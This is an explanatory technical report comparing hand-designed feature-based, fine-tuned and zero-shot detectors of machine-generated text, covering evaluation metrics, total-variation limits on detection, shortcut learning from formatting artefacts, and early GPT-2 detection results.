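# Fine-tuned and feature-based detectors of machine-generated text: how they compare and why hand-designed features tend to lose

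## The two kinds of detector and how they are scored

Detecting machine-generated text means deciding, from the text alone, whether a person or a language model wrote it. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far; systems such as ChatGPT write by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. Wu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on LLM-Generated Text Detection*, define the task as a function D(x) that equals 1 if a language model generated the text x and 0 if a person wrote it. This task excludes evidence from draft history, the author's identity, and watermarks, which are statistical signals that the maker of a generator (the language model behind a machine text) can plant in its output.

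Researchers build detectors in two main ways. They train a simple classifier on measurements chosen by hand, such as sentence length or richness of vocabulary, or they fine-tune an existing language model on texts labelled human or machine. The fine-tuned models usually perform better. *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (Wu, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) repeats the common explanation that hand-chosen measurements miss intricate patterns in the text.

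The yes-or-no label is a simplification. *Machine Generated Text* (Crothers, Japkowicz and Viktor, 2022) defines machine-generated text as any natural-language text that a machine "produced, modified, or extended", which would include a student's essay that a chatbot had polished. Most detectors, though, train on texts written entirely by a person or entirely by a machine.

### Feature-based detectors

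A hand-designed feature is a measurement that a person defined in advance. A feature-based detector computes a fixed list of these features for each text and passes the resulting row of numbers, called a feature vector, to a classifier. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) built one such detector with 22 features and another with more than 60. Lists of about 60 features are normal. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) uses 62, and *A Lightweight Approach to Detection of AI-Generated Texts Using Stylometric Features* (2025) uses 68. The features fall roughly into six groups.

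| Group | Examples | What the computation needs |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Average word and sentence length, comma density | Counting |
| Vocabulary | Share of distinct words, share of words that occur once, repeated word pairs | Counting |
| Syntax | Shares of nouns and verbs, depth of the parse tree | A tagger or parser |
| Readability | Flesch Reading Ease, Gunning Fog | A fixed formula over sentence and word length |
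| Discourse words | Hedges, connectors, stock phrases such as "it is worth noting" | A word list |
| Likelihood | Perplexity, word rank | A language model |

Many of these features were in use before anyone needed to detect machine-generated text. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) recounts that stylometry (the study of measurable writing habits) has long used function words, vocabulary richness and readability scores to work out who wrote a disputed text. Crothers and colleagues describe a more elaborate feature based on Zipf's law, which says that a word's frequency in ordinary human prose is roughly inversely proportional to its rank in the frequency list. The feature is computed by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of frequency and rank, then measuring how badly the text departs from that line.

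Modern taggers and parsers are mostly neural networks, so a detector that appears only to count features may contain one. Crothers and colleagues point out that such a detector inherits the network's vulnerability to deliberate attack.

Take an invented passage:

> The bus was late. I waited, and perhaps I should have walked, because the rain had stopped. It never came.

It has 20 words in 3 sentences, an average of 20 / 3 = 6.67 words per sentence. "The" and "I" each occur twice, so there are 18 distinct words. The type-token ratio, which *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) defines as distinct words divided by all words, is 18 / 20 = 0.90. The same work measures hedging as the number of words like "perhaps", "might" and "possibly" per 1,000 words. One hedge in 20 words is a rate of 50 per 1,000.

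The feature vector is therefore (6.67, 0.90, 50). These numbers are on very different scales, so the hedging rate would swamp the type-token ratio in a classifier that adds them up. To prevent this, the detector standardises each feature by subtracting the mean of the training texts and dividing by their standard deviation. Suppose the training texts have a mean sentence length of 18 words with a standard deviation of 5, a mean type-token ratio of 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and a mean hedging rate of 5 with a standard deviation of 5. The passage becomes (−2.27, 3.0, 9.0), which indicates short sentences, varied vocabulary and a great deal of hedging. Baidya and colleagues calculate the means and standard deviations from the training texts only, because including the test texts would leak information about them into the detector.

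The score of 9.0 is unreliable because the passage has only 20 words. Deleting "perhaps" would reduce the hedging rate to zero and put the passage one standard deviation below average. The type-token ratio has a different problem with length. It falls as a text grows, because common words repeat, so it is comparable only between texts of similar size.

Logistic regression, the simplest classifier in common use, multiplies each standardised feature by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and converts the total z to a number between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Training picks the weights that best fit the labels. With invented weights of 0.8, −0.5 and −0.1 and a constant of 0, the passage gets z = −1.81 − 1.5 − 0.9 = −4.21, and sigmoid(−4.21) is about 0.015. If the threshold for calling a text machine-written is 0.5, the classifier labels the passage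 human-written.

Logistic regression can only add evidence up, so it can't use a rule like "long sentences are suspicious, but only when hedges are rare" unless somebody supplies that combination as a feature. Other classifiers are more flexible. A support vector machine finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes, and with a suitable kernel function the boundary can curve. A random forest averages the votes of many decision trees, each a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the features. XGBoost also uses trees but builds them in sequence, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. In a comparison of detectors, a weak result for logistic regression may therefore reflect the classifier rather than the features.

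### Fine-tuned detectors

A fine-tuned detector takes the text itself as input. A tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that detection researchers use very often, has a vocabulary of 50,265 tokens. It accepts at most 512 tokens at once, so a detector built on it usually leaves out the rest of a longer document, whereas a feature-based detector can measure its features over the whole document.

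Each token then becomes a vector, which in RoBERTa's base version is a list of 768 numbers. Twelve layers recompute these vectors one after another. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from the other tokens into each token's vector, in proportions that depend on the text. The vectors that come out of the last layer are called contextual vectors because the same word gets a different vector in a different context, as "late" does in "the bus was late" and "my late uncle".

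The detector needs one vector for the whole text. A common way to get it, which Baidya and colleagues follow, is to put a special marker token at the start and keep only that marker's final vector, since attention has been mixing the rest of the text into it. Averaging over all the tokens would also work. Call the result h, the pooled representation. A small final layer, the linear head, turns it into a probability:

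p = sigmoid(Wh + b)

W is a row of 768 weights and b is a constant. (Some implementations, including that of Baidya and colleagues, compute one score per class and normalise the two, which is equivalent.) This is again logistic regression, so the two kinds of detector can end in identical arithmetic but differ in where its input comes from. The entries of a feature vector are named and stay fixed during training, while the 768 entries of h are unnamed and training changes how the model computes them.

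Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how wrong the current predictions are. Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective*, give the usual one, cross-entropy. For N training texts with labels y (1 for machine, 0 for human) and predicted probabilities p, it is

L = −(1/N) Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

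A machine text contributes 0.105 to the sum if it gets p = 0.9 and 2.303, about 22 times as much, if it gets p = 0.1, so confident mistakes dominate. The derivative of one text's loss with respect to the score Wh + b is p − y. This error passes back through the head and then through all twelve layers, and every weight along the way shifts slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. RoBERTa's base version has about 125 million such weights, and only a tiny fraction of them are in the head.

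Fine-tuning makes few updates to the model, and each one is tiny. Baidya and colleagues use a learning rate of 0.00002 and go through the training texts once, mostly in batches of 32. Their larger collection has about 33,000 texts left after they set some aside for validation, so the model is updated roughly 1,040 times.

Fine-tuning can be this brief because the model has already learned most of what it needs during pretraining. Encoders such as RoBERTa and its predecessor BERT are pretrained to predict hidden words across a huge body of text. Doing this well requires some representation of grammar, word meaning, and which words tend to appear in which contexts. ELECTRA, another encoder, was pretrained on a task closer to detection, in which it had to identify the tokens in a text that a small generator had replaced. Fine-tuning adapts these abilities to telling human from machine prose,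 so the labelled examples do not have to teach the model English.

### Likelihood features and zero-shot detectors

The boundary between the two kinds gets blurry with the last row of the table. A language model can score a text that it did not write. It reads off, at each position, the probability that it would have given to the token that actually comes next. Perplexity summarises those probabilities for a text of T tokens:

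PPL(x) = exp( −(1/T) Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

For four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the average logarithm is −1.04 and the perplexity is e^1.04, or 2.83. The text was roughly as hard to predict as a series of choices among 2.83 equally likely tokens. Machine text usually has lower perplexity than human text because generators tend to pick probable words. Another common score, the average log-likelihood, is the average logarithm itself, here −1.04.

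*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) also uses word ranks. The tool colours each word of a text by its rank in a language model's list of predictions: top 10, top 100, top 1,000, or below. Gehrmann and colleagues reasoned that most systems choose words from the top of the list, while people also choose words further down. GLTR also displays each word's probability and the entropy of each prediction, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. To test the idea, Gehrmann and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the shares of words in the four rank groups. *M4* (Wang, Mansurov and colleagues, 2023) later used a version with 14 features. Four count the words in each rank group, and the other ten describe how often the chosen word's probability was a tenth, two tenths and so on of the probability of the most likely word at that position.

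Perplexity and rank features require a neural language model to compute, but they are still hand-designed because a person chose what to measure and the model is not fine-tuned on labelled text. They can be called likelihood features.

A zero-shot detector uses a likelihood score alone, with no classifier on top. *DetectGPT* (2023) defines the setting as one without access to human or generated samples. In its method, a second model rewrites small parts of the passage many times, and the detector compares the log-probability of the original with the average for the rewrites. Machine text tends to be near a local peak in probability, so almost any change makes it less probable, while human text is not expected to show this pattern. Binoculars, a later method, divides the log-perplexity of a text under one model by a cross-perplexity, which measures how unlikely one model's predictions are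 under another. This corrects for passages that any model would find hard to predict. *SPADE* (2026) applies the same basic methods with newer scoring models, running Binoculars and a faster descendant of DetectGPT with Falcon, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models.

The term "zero-shot" is slightly misleading, because someone still has to choose the detector's threshold. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024), the threshold for Binoculars depends on the share of human texts that the researchers are willing to flag wrongly, and estimating that share requires a sample of human texts.

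Papers use conflicting names for these detectors. *MGTBench* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2023), a widely used toolkit for comparing detectors, divides them into "metric-based" methods, which use likelihood scores, and "model-based" methods, which train a classifier. It counts GLTR as metric-based. Wu and colleagues (2026) call GLTR with logistic regression model-based, because it involves training, and call a plain log-likelihood score "feature-based". Crothers and colleagues group zero-shot and fine-tuned detectors together as neural approaches, and their zero-shot category includes a trained linear layer on top of an unchanged generator. *OpenTuringBench* (2025) uses the terms of *MGTBench* but adds a logistic regression to every metric-based score, so its metric-based detectors are trained too.

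The meaning of "model-based detectors beat feature-based ones" depends on which methods a paper puts in each group. This report groups detectors by whether a person or training decides what to measure. A fine-tuned detector is a pretrained language model whose weights are updated during training for detection. A feature-based detector is a classifier trained on hand-designed features, which can include likelihood features even if a large language model computes them. A zero-shot detector compares a likelihood score with a threshold. Some designs fit none of these categories, such as a classifier trained on vectors from a frozen language model, since people didn't design those vectors and training the detector doesn't change them.

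### Thresholds and scores

All of these detectors produce a number and then compare it with a threshold. Suppose that a detector examines 100 human and 100 machine texts, catches 90 of the machine texts and wrongly flags 5 of the human ones. The false positive rate is the share of human texts flagged, 5 / 100 = 0.05. Recall is the share of machine texts caught, 90 / 100 = 0.90. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are machine-written, 90 / 95 = 0.947. F1 combines precision and recall in a single figure, their harmonic mean:

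F1 = 2 × 0.947 × 0.90 / (0.947 + 0.90) = 0.923

Balanced accuracy averages the share of machine texts and the share of human texts labelled correctly, (0.90 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.925. Here it equals plain accuracy, 185 correct out of 200, because the classes are the same size. The two scores differ when the classes are unequal, as in the second column below, which adds 900 human texts and keeps the same detector and threshold.

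| | 100 human, 100 machine | 1,000 human, 100 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Machine texts caught | 90 | 90 |
| Human texts flagged | 5 | 50 |
| False positive rate | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Precision | 0.947 | 0.643 |
| F1 | 0.923 | 0.750 |
| Plain accuracy | 0.925 | 0.945 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.925 | 0.925 |

From the first column to the second, F1 falls and plain accuracy rises, although the detector is no worse. F1 figures are therefore not comparable between collections with different proportions of human and machine text. Plain accuracy can also mislead, since a detector that labelled everything human would score 0.909 in the second column without detecting any machine text. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.5. F1 also depends on which class counts as positive. With human texts as the positive class, F1 in the first column is 0.927 instead of 0.923, and some authors report an average over both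 classes. The gap is small here but can be large for a detector whose error rates differ widely between the two classes.

A different threshold would change every row of the table except the class sizes. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random machine text scores higher than a random human text. Suppose three machine texts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three human texts score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The machine text scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so AUROC is 8 / 9 = 0.89. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and ranking every machine text above every human text gives 1. The 90 and the 5 in the example above are not enough to calculate AUROC, because it depends on the scores of all 200 texts.

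Because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, it is good for comparing detectors but rather poor for deciding whether to use one. A school that accuses students based on a score cares about the false positive rate at the threshold it uses, and may want to know how many machine texts the detector catches when that rate is held at 1 in 100 or lower. Two detectors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of machine texts at such low false positive rates.

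### Familiar and unfamiliar text

Any of these figures also depends on where the test texts came from. Researchers often collect one set of texts, split it at random, train on the larger part and test on the rest. The test texts are then familiar: they share their sources and generators with the training texts. Unfamiliar text comes from a subject, genre or generator that was absent from training. (The technical terms are in-distribution and out-of-distribution.)

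A random split leaves the same quirks of data collection in both the training and test sets. If the machine answers are longer than the human ones, length alone will separate the classes in both sets, and the score will look excellent. Baidya and colleagues guard against this by matching each human answer with a machine answer within 20 per cent of its word count. They can't match on everything, though, and a detector of either kind may rely on some regularity that nobody checked.

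Detectors should be tested on unfamiliar text, but text can be unfamiliar in several ways. Baidya and colleagues train and test on two collections in all four combinations. HC3 pairs human answers with ChatGPT's, and ELI5 pairs them with answers from a smaller model, Mistral-7B. Moving from one collection to the other changes the generator but only partly changes the subject, because about 69 per cent of the HC3 pairs come from the same Reddit forum that supplied ELI5. Wang and colleagues test the two changes separately, moving between domains such as Wikipedia and scientific abstracts with the generator fixed, and changing the generator with the domain fixed.

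Unfamiliar text can disrupt the order of the scores, which lowers AUROC, or it can leave the order mostly intact but push all the scores to one side of the threshold. Baidya and colleagues saw the second problem with DeBERTa, another pretrained encoder. After training on HC3, it reached an AUROC of 0.876 on ELI5 but an accuracy of only 0.573. Human answers scored 0.85 on average, far above the threshold of 0.5. A new threshold would have recovered much of the lost accuracy, but choosing one requires labelled texts from the new source, which are often unavailable when a detector is in use.

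## Why a fixed list of features can lose information

The common explanation for why fine-tuned detectors lead is that hand-chosen measurements miss intricate patterns in the text. Wu and colleagues (2026) say these omissions also make feature-based detectors generalise poorly to new generators. Wu and colleagues (2025) add that a model trained on the full text finds useful features by itself and usually detects better as a result. Both papers offer these claims as background to a new detection method, not as findings. The 2026 paper's criticism also mainly concerns likelihood scores, which make up most of its feature-based class, rather than sentence lengths and word counts. Closer evidence on those simpler measurements appears in a survey by Wu and colleagues (2023), which cites experiments by Schaaff, Schlippe and Mindner. In these experiments, classifiers built on linguistic features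 handled ambiguous meaning badly and often did worse than those built on neural features.

The argument against fixed feature lists conflates three problems that need different solutions. The list may omit a cue, which someone then has to add. It may include the cue but average it over the document, which erases where and in what context the cue occurs. Measuring smaller pieces of text would help with that. Or the features may contain the evidence but the classifier is too simple to combine them, in which case a better classifier solves the problem without changing the list.

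### Omitted cues, averages and interactions

Omissions are hard to avoid because the useful cues keep changing. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) cites a survey by Terčon and colleagues, who concluded that no single feature reliably identifies machine text and that each feature's importance varies with the generator and the dataset. Of the 14 features in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, entropy and vocabulary richness best separate fully generated text from human text. Lexical density, the share of words that carry content, contributes little to that comparison, but it changes the most when a model only edits a human draft. Anyone who chose features to detect fully generated text might well leave out the best cue for edited text.

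The same generator leaves different traces in its text depending on how it samples words. It can draw each word from the k most probable ones (top-k sampling) or from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to p (top-p sampling). Crothers and colleagues report that a feature-based detector trained on text from one method can do worse on text from the other.

Averaging a feature over a document also loses information, because it discards where the feature occurs. A text that hedges its opening claims and one that hedges only its conclusion can both have a hedging rate of 5 per 1,000 words. Researchers can recover some of this information by hand, as *Beyond checkmate* (2025) does by dividing each document into three segments and measuring the features in each. Averaging over a whole collection can hide differences too. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024) recounts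 an earlier study in which the shares of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech did not differ significantly between human and machine text across all generators and domains together, but began to diverge within subsets of them. *Fingerprints* itself favours simple features, concluding that the differences are largely consistent within a family of models and can support a robust classifier.

Wu and colleagues (2026) use "human-like characteristics" to mean stretches of machine text that a person could just as well have written, such as "Thank you for your letter". To show that these exist, they counted sentences that occur in both the human and the machine texts of four datasets. The proportions were mostly small but above zero, and exact matches give only a lower bound on how much of this text there is.

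Such human-like passages pull any document average towards the human side, but they are a problem for fine-tuned detectors too. Wu and colleagues propose having the detector score short sequences of sentences, drop a limited number that it confidently rates as human, and score the rest. They applied this to several fine-tuned detectors trained on ChatGPT text and tested them on essays from six generators, with the false positive rate held at 0.5 per cent. The average share of machine essays caught rose from 54.6 to 60.4 per cent for one RoBERTa detector and from 70.3 to 81.8 per cent for another. These gains suggest that the detectors had not already been discounting the human-like passages.

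A classifier can miss an interaction between features. Suppose that half of the human texts have long sentences and many hedges, and the other half have short sentences and few hedges. Half of the machine texts have long sentences and few hedges, and the other half have short sentences and many hedges. Neither feature is useful alone, so logistic regression fitted to these texts gives both features zero weight and does no better than chance. A decision tree that splits on sentence length and then on hedges can label every text correctly using the same two features. Many feature-based detectors use random forests or XGBoost, so this limitation applies only to some of them.

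### Total variation and data processing

A theorem supports the claims about omission and averaging. Let H(x) be the probability that a human text is exactly x, and M(x) the probability that a machine text is. The total variation distance between the two distributions is

TV(M, H) = ½ Σ |M(x) − H(x)|

with the sum over all possible texts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no text could come from both. An equivalent definition is more useful here. Take any yes-or-no test on a text, and subtract the share of human texts that pass it from the share of machine texts that pass it. TV is the largest difference that any test can produce.

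A detector with a threshold is such a test, and its difference is recall minus the false positive rate. With equal numbers of human and machine texts,

accuracy = ½ (recall + 1 − false positive rate) = ½ (1 + recall − false positive rate)

so accuracy cannot exceed (1 + TV)/2. The detector that reaches this limit labels a text machine-written whenever M(x) is at least H(x). Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, start from the same fact in the form of Le Cam's lemma: the false positive rate and the share of missed machine texts add up to at least 1 − TV.

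Now replace each text x with its feature vector φ(x). Any test on the features is also a test on the text, because one can compute the features first and then apply the test. The reverse does not hold, since two texts with the same feature vector must get the same verdict. The tests on features are therefore a subset of the tests on texts, and the largest difference within a subset cannot be greater than the largest difference overall:

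TV(φ(M), φ(H)) ≤ TV(M, H)

This is the data processing inequality for total variation. No calculation on a text can make the two classes easier to separate than they are in the text itself.

A detector that uses only a fixed list of features can still match the best possible detector, as long as the features never have the same values for a text that a machine is more likely to write and a text that a person is more likely to write. The list could meet this condition even if it ignored the topic, the names and most of the wording.

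### A hedge in one of two places

Suppose every text contains exactly one hedging phrase, in either place A or place B. People put it in A with probability 0.8 and machines with probability 0.3. The texts do not differ in any other way.

The number of hedges is 1 in every text, so a detector that uses the count has a TV of 0 to work with and an accuracy of 50 per cent. For a detector that uses the position,

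TV = ½ (|0.3 − 0.8| + |0.7 − 0.2|) = 0.5

and the best accuracy is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 75 per cent. The rule is to label A human and B machine, which is right for 80 per cent of human texts and 70 per cent of machine texts.

Longer texts widen the gap. If each text has ten hedging phrases, and the writer places each one independently with the same probabilities as before, the best rule labels a text human when six or more are in place A. This rule correctly labels 96.7 per cent of human texts and 95.3 per cent of machine texts, an accuracy of 96.0 per cent.

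| Hedges per text | Accuracy from the count | Best accuracy from the positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 50% | 77.5% |
| 5 | 50% | 89.0% |
| 10 | 50% | 96.0% |
| 20 | 50% | 99.2% |

A detector that uses only the count stays at 50 per cent accuracy because every text of a given length has the same count. More text doesn't help a detector if its measurement removes the difference between human and machine text.

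A person could easily fix this detector by adding "number of hedges in place A" to the list. That number preserves all the relevant information in the example, so no fine-tuned model could do better. But someone has to think of the feature before adding it, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn it from the training data.

Real hedge counts are also more useful than the one in this example. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites Bakhshi, who analysed 225 argumentative texts and found an excess of uncertainty markers in the machine texts. It also mentions a classifier by Desaire and colleagues that used ready-made features to separate chemistry papers by people from GPT-3.5 text with an accuracy above 99 per cent. If the classes were equal in size, the formula above implies a TV of at least 0.98 between the feature vectors. Since TV cannot exceed 1, the list can have lost at most 0.02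 of the distance on those texts. Good results on one type of text may not carry over to another, however, and *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* notes that studies almost never report how a change of genre affects a feature.

Chakraborty and colleagues took 500 news articles and 500 Wikipedia passages, had GPT-2 produce a counterpart to each, and estimated the AUROC of the best possible detector from word sequences of increasing length. The estimate rose from 58 per cent with single words, which carry no information about order, to 97 per cent with six-word sequences. This fits the claim that order and context hold much of the evidence, but the rise probably overstates how much. Most six-word sequences occur only once in a sample of that size, so their raw frequencies would differ greatly even between two sets of human articles.

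### Limits on any detector

Total variation also sets a limit on AUROC. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that for any detector

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

At any threshold, recall is at most the false positive rate plus TV, and never exceeds 1. A plot of this ceiling against the false positive rate starts at TV, rises to 1 and then stays flat, and the area under it is the right-hand side. A TV of 0.1 limits AUROC to 0.595, and a TV of 0.5 limits it to 0.875. Applications that can't tolerate false accusations need a much higher TV. Catching 90 per cent of machine texts at a false positive rate of 1 per cent requires a TV of at least 0.89.

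Even the best detector cannot always reach the bound. Sadasivan and colleagues show that for every human distribution there is some machine distribution for which the best detector reaches it. The hedge example contradicts the stronger claim by Chakraborty and colleagues that this holds for any pair of distributions. With one hedge per text, a machine text scores higher than a human one in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 per cent of pairs and ties in 38 per cent. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.75, below the bound of 0.875.

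Sadasivan and colleagues argue that detection will get harder because better generators imitate human text more closely, which lowers the total variation distance (TV) between the two. There are too many possible texts to calculate this distance directly, so they divided the token vocabulary into five groups, replaced each token with its group's label, and compared the resulting sequences from GPT-2 with those from human web pages. The estimated distance fell steadily from the smallest GPT-2 model to the largest.

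Replacing about 50,000 tokens with five labels is itself a very coarse hand-designed feature. By the data processing inequality, the distance between the recoded texts can't exceed the distance between the originals. The experiment shows that larger models match human text better at this level of detail, but it can't show how much difference remains in the full text. A fine-tuned detector might still find large differences there.

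The reply from Chakraborty and colleagues is that a small TV for one sample does not prevent detection from many. Their example is a suspected bot on Twitter, where an investigator can collect hundreds of posts. If all n samples are independent and come from the same source, the TV between the two collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. The number needed to reach an AUROC of ε grows in proportion to

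(1/δ²) log(1/(1 − ε))

where δ is the TV for one sample. Halving δ quadruples the number of samples, but as long as δ is above zero, some number is enough.

Wu and colleagues (2025) give limits for the TV of a text made of n independent pieces, allowing for a proportion α of human-like material in the machine text:

1 − 2 exp(−n(1 − α)²δ²/2) ≤ TV ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)^(n(1 − α))

For ten hedges, with δ = 0.5 and α = 0, this puts TV between 0.43 and 0.999. The true value is 0.92, so the limits are correct but loose. If half of a machine text is human-like, (1 − α)² is a quarter, so the sample-size formula of Wu and colleagues (2026) requires about four times as many sentences.

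Sentences in real text are not independent, so a second sentence about a hospital provides less new evidence than a sentence on a new subject. Chakraborty and colleagues add terms to their formula that raise the required number of samples as the dependence gets stronger. A teacher with one essay also can't collect more samples the way someone investigating a Twitter account can. In *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) compare the two results and conclude that neither means much without knowing how much text is available.

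These limits apply equally to both kinds of detector, as does the benefit of extra text. When Chakraborty and colleagues gave a logistic regression on word counts two passages from the same source instead of one, its AUROC rose from 73 to 97 per cent. OpenAI's fine-tuned RoBERTa detectors also improved markedly with longer sequences. For a feature-based detector, however, δ is the distance between the features rather than the texts. If the features reduce this distance to zero, as the hedge count did, the upper limit above is zero for every n.

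### What is possible and what training achieves

The data processing inequality also applies to learned representations, so it is a weaker argument for fine-tuning than it may appear. The pooled vector h that a fine-tuned model passes to its final layer is a function of the text, as is the tokeniser's output. RoBERTa's 512-token limit also discards part of any longer document.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, found a case where a fixed list of features retained more information than a fine-tuned model. On three sets of scientific abstracts, a logistic regression with 27 surface features, such as word length and the rate of line breaks, reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) between 0.951 and 0.997, while a fine-tuned DeBERTa scored between 0.769 and 0.824. The strongest cue, which turned out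 to be an accident of data collection, was in the line breaks and double spaces. Voznyuk and Grabovoy point out that SentencePiece-type tokenisers, which DeBERTa uses, discard this cue before the model receives any input.

There is also a gap between what a representation permits and what a detector learns from a limited number of labelled texts. Statisticians divide the shortfall into two parts:

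error of the trained detector − lowest possible error = approximation error + estimation error

Approximation error is the difference in error between the best rule the detector could express and the best rule of any kind. Estimation error is the difference in error between the rule training found and the best rule the detector could express. With ten hedges, the lowest possible error is 4 per cent. The hedge count has an error of at least 50 per cent, so its approximation error is 46 points. Its estimation error is zero because there is nothing to learn.

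A detector at the other extreme treats each sequence of ten positions (AABAB and so on) as a separate case and learns the more common label for each. It can express the best rule, so its approximation error is zero. But there are 2^10 = 1,024 sequences, so with 100 training texts it has no example for at least 924 of them and has to guess. A detector that uses the number of hedges in place A can express the same rule and has only eleven cases to learn. With few labelled texts, it would usually be more accurate, even though both detectors have access to all the relevant information.

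The main theoretical argument for a short list of features is that a well-chosen feature spares the detector from learning something a person already knows. In 2021, most detection methods relied on large language models that took a lot of computing power to run, and *Feature-based detection of automated language models* argued that carefully crafted features and a simple classifier could compete with them. Ghosal and colleagues list as a drawback of trained classifiers that it is difficult to collect enough labelled data, especially when the classifiers have to cover many domains.

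RoBERTa starts from pretraining, and fine-tuning changes it only slightly, so training it on a few thousand texts need not produce the enormous estimation error one might expect from its roughly 125 million weights. It behaves much less like the detector with 1,024 separate cases than its size suggests. Neither the inequality nor the number of weights is enough to calculate its estimation error, so the comparison needs experiments.

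A trained model can miss information in its input, even with plenty of data. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, neural detectors were much better at detecting that a language model had edited a text, while stylometric classifiers were much better at telling edited text from fully generated text. The stylometric features are calculated from the same text, so the neural detectors could in principle have computed something equivalent.

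### Shortcut learning

Approximation and estimation error are both defined for test texts that come from the same distribution as the training texts. Shortcut learning causes a different kind of error, which appears when the distribution changes. A model learns a cue that predicts the labels in its training collection only because of how that collection was assembled, and the cue disappears or reverses in other collections. The model has fitted its training data correctly, so more data from the same source would only make it rely more on the cue.

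The line breaks that Voznyuk and Grabovoy found are a clear example. In two widely used benchmarks, the human abstracts from arXiv kept the line wrapping of their source, with a median line length of 76 characters. The machine abstracts came from a generator as single blocks, with a median line length of about 480 characters. Every human abstract contained a double space, compared with about 2 per cent of the machine ones. The rule "a double space means human" was 99 per cent accurate on one of the benchmarks without using any of the text's words.

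To test whether existing detectors rely on line breaks, Voznyuk and Grabovoy rewrapped machine abstracts to match the human pattern without changing any words. As a control, they rewrapped them to match the machine pattern. The machine scores from a public RoBERTa detector trained on HC3 fell by 0.20 to 0.27 more with the human pattern than with the control. An extra 42 to 58 per cent of the machine abstracts it had originally caught were now classified as human. In another collection, where the machine texts had the line breaks and the human texts did not, the effect reversed, as expected if formatting was responsible. RADAR, a detector trained against a paraphrasing model that tries to fool it, was hardly affected by the reformatting on the arXiv abstracts.

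Flexible models are at particular risk because they can pick up cues that nobody listed or checked. This may be one reason for a pattern that *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?* (Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) reports, in which supervised detectors do very well on familiar domains and much worse on others. Hand-designed features offer only partial protection. The logistic regression with 27 surface features used the line breaks more successfully than any other detector in the comparison. But its features have names, so a person who sees a large weight on line breaks can suspect the feature and delete it.

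Leaving out information can improve a detector when that information is a shortcut. Accidental differences between the human and machine texts in a particular collection increase the TV between them, and a representation that preserves all of the TV also preserves those differences. Voznyuk and Grabovoy tested detectors on benchmarks without the formatting differences found in some training collections. Removing those differences before training raised macro-F1 from 0.33 to 0.65. A detector that gives every text the same label scores 0.33 when the classes are equal in size.

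## Early comparisons, from GPT-2 to ChatGPT

The comparison of detectors on modern generators began in 2019. That February, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model in four sizes, which it released one at a time over nine months because it worried about misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) tested several ways of telling GPT-2's output from WebText, the collection of web pages OpenAI had trained it on. Half of the texts were human-written, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

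Their simplest detector was a logistic regression on TF-IDF scores. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) counts each word and each pair of neighbouring words in a text, then gives less weight to those that occur in many texts. A person fixed the formula, so these are hand-designed features, but nobody picked the individual words. Accuracy depended on the generator's size and on how it sampled:

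| How GPT-2 chose each token | 124 million parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| From all tokens, with unchanged probabilities | 88% | 74% |
| From the 40 most probable tokens (top-k) | 97% | 93% |

A zero-shot detector that put a threshold on a text's total probability did worse than the word counts, scoring 83 to 85 per cent on top-k text.

Fine-tuned RoBERTa detected text from the largest GPT-2 with about 95 per cent accuracy. Nucleus (top-p) sampling produced the best training texts. A detector trained on them scored 96.0 per cent on nucleus text, 96.4 per cent on top-k text and 94.4 per cent on text from the full distribution. A detector trained on top-k text scored about 99 per cent on other top-k text but about 50 per cent on text from the full distribution, no better than guessing. These tests used passages of 510 tokens. Accuracy fell to about 90 per cent at 100 tokens,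 or roughly 70 English words.

RoBERTa therefore led the word counts by about 20 points on text from the full distribution and by much less on top-k text.

### Why top-k sampling leaves traces

At any point in a text, most tokens in a generator's vocabulary would be bad choices. Each is very unlikely, but there are tens of thousands of them. If their combined probability is 2 per cent at each step, the chance that a 200-token text contains none of them is 0.98^200, or 1.8 per cent. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, attribute the incoherence of text sampled from the full distribution to this unreliable tail. A bad token also becomes part of the context for later tokens, which makes recovery difficult.

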